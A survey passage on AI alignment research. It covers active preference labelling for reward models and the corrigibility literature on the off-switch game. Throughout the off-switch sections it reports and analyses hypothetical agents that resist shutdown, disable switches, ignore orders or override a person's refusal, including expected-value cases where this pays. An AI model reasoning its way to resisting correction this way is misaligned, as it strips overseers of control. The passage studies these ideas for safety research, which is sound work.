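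Their own bound depends on the particular problem. The goal is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a fixed pool, with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term is

ρ* = min_λ max_z [ zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z / (w · z)² ], where H(λ) = Σ_z λ_z σ′(w · z) z zᵀ.

Here λ_z is the share of labels given to pair z, and σ′ is the slope of σ. The numerator measures how uncertain a pair's reward difference remains with labels divided this way, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. A pair therefore needs many labels if its two responses are almost equally good.

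Suppose there are 100 pairs and the labels for one reveal nothing about the others. In 99 of them the rewards differ by 1, so people pick the better response 73% of the time. In the last pair the rewards differ by only 0.1, and that falls to 52.5%. Each pair contributes 1/(σ′(g) g²) to ρ*, where g is its reward difference. This is about 5 for each clear pair and 401 for the near-tie, so ρ* is about 905. If every pair received the same number of labels, the corresponding figure would be 40,100, about 44 times as high. Active selection can therefore save many labels when a few pairs are much harder than the rest, but it would save none if all 100 differences were 0.1.

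Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound, which shows that no algorithm that works for every reward function of this type could do much better on the main term. In the example, any such algorithm needs at least 3,000 labels on average to have a 95% chance of getting all 100 pairs right. But the full upper bound is far higher, because the algorithm begins with a warm-up phase that, by their formula, would alone take more than 200 million labels in this example. The upper bound shows how the number of labels depends on the problem, but developers could not use it to set a labelling budget.

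The goal is also questionable, because in the example 44% of the labels would ideally go to the near-tie, where choosing the wrong response loses only 0.1. Developers who care about expected reward would do better to stop once they have settled the 99 clear pairs. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained on it.

Several of their assumptions rarely hold in practice. The true reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, but developers usually train the features too. One set of weights has to describe all the annotators, who may want different things. No pair can be an exact tie. The algorithm can query the same pair many times and get independent answers, but a real dataset often has only one label per pair. The pool of pairs is fixed, but the language model writes new kinds of responses as it improves.

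Some algorithms also need an answer before they can choose the next question. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls requiring human feedback at every round impractical, and proposes updating less often to reduce annotators' work.

### A test with human labels

Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler rule, which they tested on human labels. The program computes a range for the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair, then requests a label for the pair whose range would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. Suppose the estimates are 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.8 for another. The program requests a label for the second pair because the first range, though wider, lies entirely above zero and so already shows which response is better.

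They used a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic and trained only the weights of the reward model, in batches of 50 labels. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on labels chosen by their rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than those trained on labels chosen at random or by four other rules. They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models gave higher average scores to the responses picked by the models trained with their rule, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. People had labelled every pair before the experiment began, so the test shows which existing labels were most useful. It doesn't show how people would have answered a series of mostly close comparisons.

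## Does uncertainty about the objective give an agent reason to defer to people?

Stuart Russell and others have proposed making machines safer by leaving them uncertain about what people want. Such an agent would ask before acting and let people switch it off, because their decisions are evidence about what they want. The argument works under its assumptions, but the incentive to defer can be small, and it can vanish if the person makes mistakes or the agent's model of the person is wrong.

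### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering one action, which is worth U to a person. The robot wants to do what is best for the person but has only a belief about U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the switch.

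Suppose the person knows U and never makes a mistake, so they switch the robot off exactly when U is negative. Let G = E[max(U, 0)] be the expected benefit from the cases in which the action is good, and L = E[max(−U, 0)] the expected loss from the cases in which it is bad. Acting at once is then worth G − L. Waiting is worth G, because the person prevents all the losses. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

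G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

The robot's expected gain from deferring is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This gain equals the EVPI for a choice between acting and switching off, because only the sign of U matters for that choice. The result is therefore a case of Good's theorem, with the person's decision as the free information.

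Russell illustrates it with a hotel booking, an example Neth also uses. Rob, a personal assistant, can book Alice an expensive hotel. In the first row of the table, Rob believes that the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. There is a 60% chance that she would like it, with an average value of 30 if she does, so G is 18. In the second row, Rob has learned more and is 90% sure that she would like it.

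| Range of possible worth | G | L | Book at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 40.5 |

Rob should ask in both cases, but asking gains 8 in the first and only 0.5 in the second. If answering took time worth 1 unit to Alice, Rob should ask in the first case and book at once in the second. Freedman and Gleave point out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) that people would not want an assistant that always asked. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be practically useless.

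The robot gains from waiting only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off with some fixed probability, regardless of what the action was worth, waiting could never be worth more than the better of the other two options. An agent that stores only the mean reward, under which the hotel is worth exactly 10, also gains nothing by waiting.

### People who make mistakes

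Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who sometimes presses the switch when the action is good, or fails to press it when the action is bad. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is the rate at which the person's probability of approving rises with U. A correction occurs when the person overrides the robot's best guess, by stopping an action with a positive mean or allowing one with a negative mean.

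For example, suppose σ is 30 and the person misjudges the action's worth by a random error with a standard deviation of 40. If μ is 10, the gain is 7.0 − 4.2 = 2.8, so the robot should wait. If μ is 40, the gain is 5.2 − 8.5 = −3.3, so the robot should act at once. The person is equally reliable in both cases, but a mistaken veto loses more when the action is probably very good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

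Designers could strengthen a robot's incentive to defer to people by making the robot less certain about the objective than its evidence warrants. But the robot would then choose worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can ignore it. The paper proves that the best policy is to obey every order if and only if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise, the robot learns about the reward from the orders and disobeys when it expects to do better. It obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best. If its model of the person is right, this disobedience benefits the person.

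### When nothing is left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the reason to defer is temporary, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose Rob can learn Alice's tastes from her old hotel reviews. Rob could prevent her from cancelling, read the reviews, and book only if she would like the hotel. This is worth 18, the same as asking her. If the reviews also showed which of several hotels she would like best, bypassing her would be worth more than asking her about one hotel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it can, and then decide.

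Russell and Yudkowsky debated the objection in the blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In its example, an AI system is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and someone rushes to switch it off. This is evidence against blue paperclips. The system could let people take over, but it expects a better result if it stays on, finds out which of the other two they want, and makes that.

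Russell replied that the off-switch result covers every action, including "stay on and keep observing", so the robot should announce that plan too and let the person veto it, unless it already knows what the person would decide. He added that the system in the example is certain of something false, which could happen only if its prior gave every other objective zero probability. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee that point and protect itself in the meantime. In his view, any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the agent with a mean reward far from what people value.

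Russell's first reply works if the person can judge the whole plan correctly, but over many rounds the answers available to the person also matter. Freedman and Gleave describe a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot infers that this action is harmful, but the second might be useful in the 99 rounds left, so it stays on and proposes the second. The problem disappears if the person can also answer "wait". Someone who wanted the second action would say "wait", so "switch off" means that neither action is worth taking. Even the disobedient robot does not carry out the plan the person rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating openness to correction as a matter of degree.

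In the discussion under Michael Cohen's post on information gain, Rohin Shah accepted that a fully updated agent would prevent people from shutting it down, but did not think this was the main problem. If the agent's prior includes the true reward function and it interprets its evidence correctly, it will end up doing what people want. Shah called such an agent aligned but not corrigible, meaning that it has the right goals but does not accept correction. He saw the real dangers as a prior that leaves out the true reward function and a wrong response model, which is the agent's model of what a person's behaviour would mean under each possible reward. Because the response model covers every possible reward, designers cannot simply check it against the world.

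Shah's reply explains when resisting shutdown would be harmful, but people need an off switch most when the designers have made one of these errors.

### A prior that omits the truth

Russell argued that a small error in the prior may not matter. If the agent's final objective gives people 99.9% of what the true one would, they are probably still far better off than without its help. The 99.9% figure measures the result of the error rather than its size. If the agent's reward function is wrong by at most ε for every state and action, its policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), but a programming mistake can make ε large.

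*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. But with probability 0.1 the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1.

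The faulty robot takes the risky action regardless of what the person says, because it believes that action is better under both values of θ. In 5% of cases the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected total. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the total is negative whatever the person does. Letting the person order a shutdown before the harm occurs does not help, because the robot ignores the order. Although it is uncertain about θ, it expects to do better by continuing under either value.

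If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. The expected total is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can shut it down. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down instead of doing its job. A reward equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down leaves it indifferent, so even a tiny reward for avoiding the switch would make it avoid the switch.

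Freedman and Gleave point out that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Carey answers that an off switch is supposed to work when everything else has failed. He recommends a small shutdown module that does not depend on the prior or the reward function and has code simple enough to verify. The rest of the system would still have to lack any incentive to remove the module.

Milli and colleagues find that a robot obeys less than it should when its model lacks a feature the person cares about, and obeys more when its model has extra, irrelevant features. They also propose using the robot's response to the first order to detect missing features. A robot that plans for the reward function that makes the person's orders most probable should nearly always obey the first one. If it would not, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should obey.

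### A wrong response model

A robot can also be impossible to correct when the true goal is in its prior. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks already stand in a column, and the person places the third. The robot thinks the person wants either an L or a second shape. The next block can go on top of the column or beside it for the L, but it has to go beside the column for the second shape.

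The robot's response model assumes that the person builds as if alone and picks at random among the placements that suit their goal. A block beside the column then has probability 1 under the second shape and ½ under the L. If the second shape had probability b beforehand, it now has probability

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

With b = 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot finishes the L. It also finishes the L if the person puts the block on top instead. Whenever b is below ⅓, a person who wants the second shape cannot get it, even though they have made no mistake.

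The robot does better if it assumes the person expects it to draw conclusions from their actions. Someone who wanted the L would put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt. A block beside the column therefore indicates the second shape, and one move is enough to correct the robot.

### Misleading answers

Neth argues that an agent may refuse to defer even if its prior and response model are reasonable. One reason is that agents that are averse to risk, or unsure that they will update correctly, can refuse free information. Another is that an answer may not reflect what the person wants, because the agent misheard it or because the person was lying or deceiving themselves.

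Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Asking and then doing as she says is worth

(1 − ε)G − εL,

because Rob now misses some good bookings and makes some bad ones. When booking is the best choice without asking, this is better than booking at once only if

ε < L/(G + L).

In the first version of the example, the limit is 8/26, or about 31%. In the second, where Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, it is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. With ε = 0.02, asking is then worth 40.5 − 41 × 0.02 = 39.68, less than the 40 from booking at once. The condition fails for any positive ε if Rob is confident enough.

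This does not contradict Good's theorem, because an agent that defers learns the answer but gives up the option of overriding it. If Rob could hear the answer and then decide, asking would be worth 40. He would book the hotel whatever Alice said, because even after a "no" there is about a 16% chance that she would like it, and booking it is worth about 2.8 on average.

One could reply that Rob is right to do this if its beliefs are reasonable. Obeying a "no" then loses more value on average than it saves, because the hotel would benefit Alice far more if she liked it than it would harm her if she did not. Neth accepts this but points out that Rob's behaviour then depends on its prior. The off-switch game was meant to remove the need to specify a reward function correctly, but a correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard to specify. Rare failures can matter too. Russell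 imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, which people could not reverse if a confident agent carried it out without asking.

### When each side knows something different

So far, the person has known everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The code works properly on only one of two equally likely versions of the operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the user knows which version the computer has.

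| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1 should say no, because running the code is worth −1 on average. A user with version 2 should say yes, because it is worth 2. The expected value is 1. The best plan is to run code for version 1 without asking and to ask only about code for version 2. This has an expected value of 1.75, so always asking is worse even though the user never makes a mistake.

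If the assistant could tell the user which code it had written, always asking would yield 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, or has observed nothing useful that the user does not already know. When neither condition holds, giving the user more information can lead the assistant to defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, for an expected result of 1. If the user sees the whole number, always asking yields 7/6, but running one of the two types of code without asking yields 4/3.

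In these examples, bypassing the user is good for the user, because the agent and the user have the same payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff may not capture everything the user wants, so an agent that maximises it could avoid shutdown when the user would object. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Choices people cannot make

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a robot that first learns from a person's comparisons and then decides whether to defer. They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot should defer only if it is uncertain about the person's utility function. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

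The researchers conclude that designers should not use models that give no measure of uncertainty. Uncertainty is necessary for deference here but not sufficient, as the hotel example shows. The researchers also interpret a failure to defer as disabling the off switch, but Freedman and Gleave note that a robot that acts without asking may still shut down if told to.

A second paper by the same researchers, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), examines options that a person cannot rank. Alice may have no settled view on whether a cheap hotel far away is better than an expensive one nearby. If Rob makes her choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversal as a mistake and have less reason to defer to her. The paper therefore recommends letting people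 answer that they cannot compare two options, which the comparisons used to train language models usually do not allow.

They also propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of reward from a task could justify disobeying one. The robot would then obey even when the instruction taught it nothing about the task. The drawback is that if the robot can never be quite sure it will obey, it should accept any loss on the task to make disobedience even slightly less likely.

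*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests a less extreme reason to obey. An agent that cares about people's preferences will probably care about disobeying them, because a request itself expresses a preference. In the hotel example with ε = 0.02, Rob gains about 2.8 on average by booking after Alice says no. If her dislike of being overruled outweighs that gain, Rob should do as she says. Rob would still prefer to book without asking, unless she also minds not being asked.
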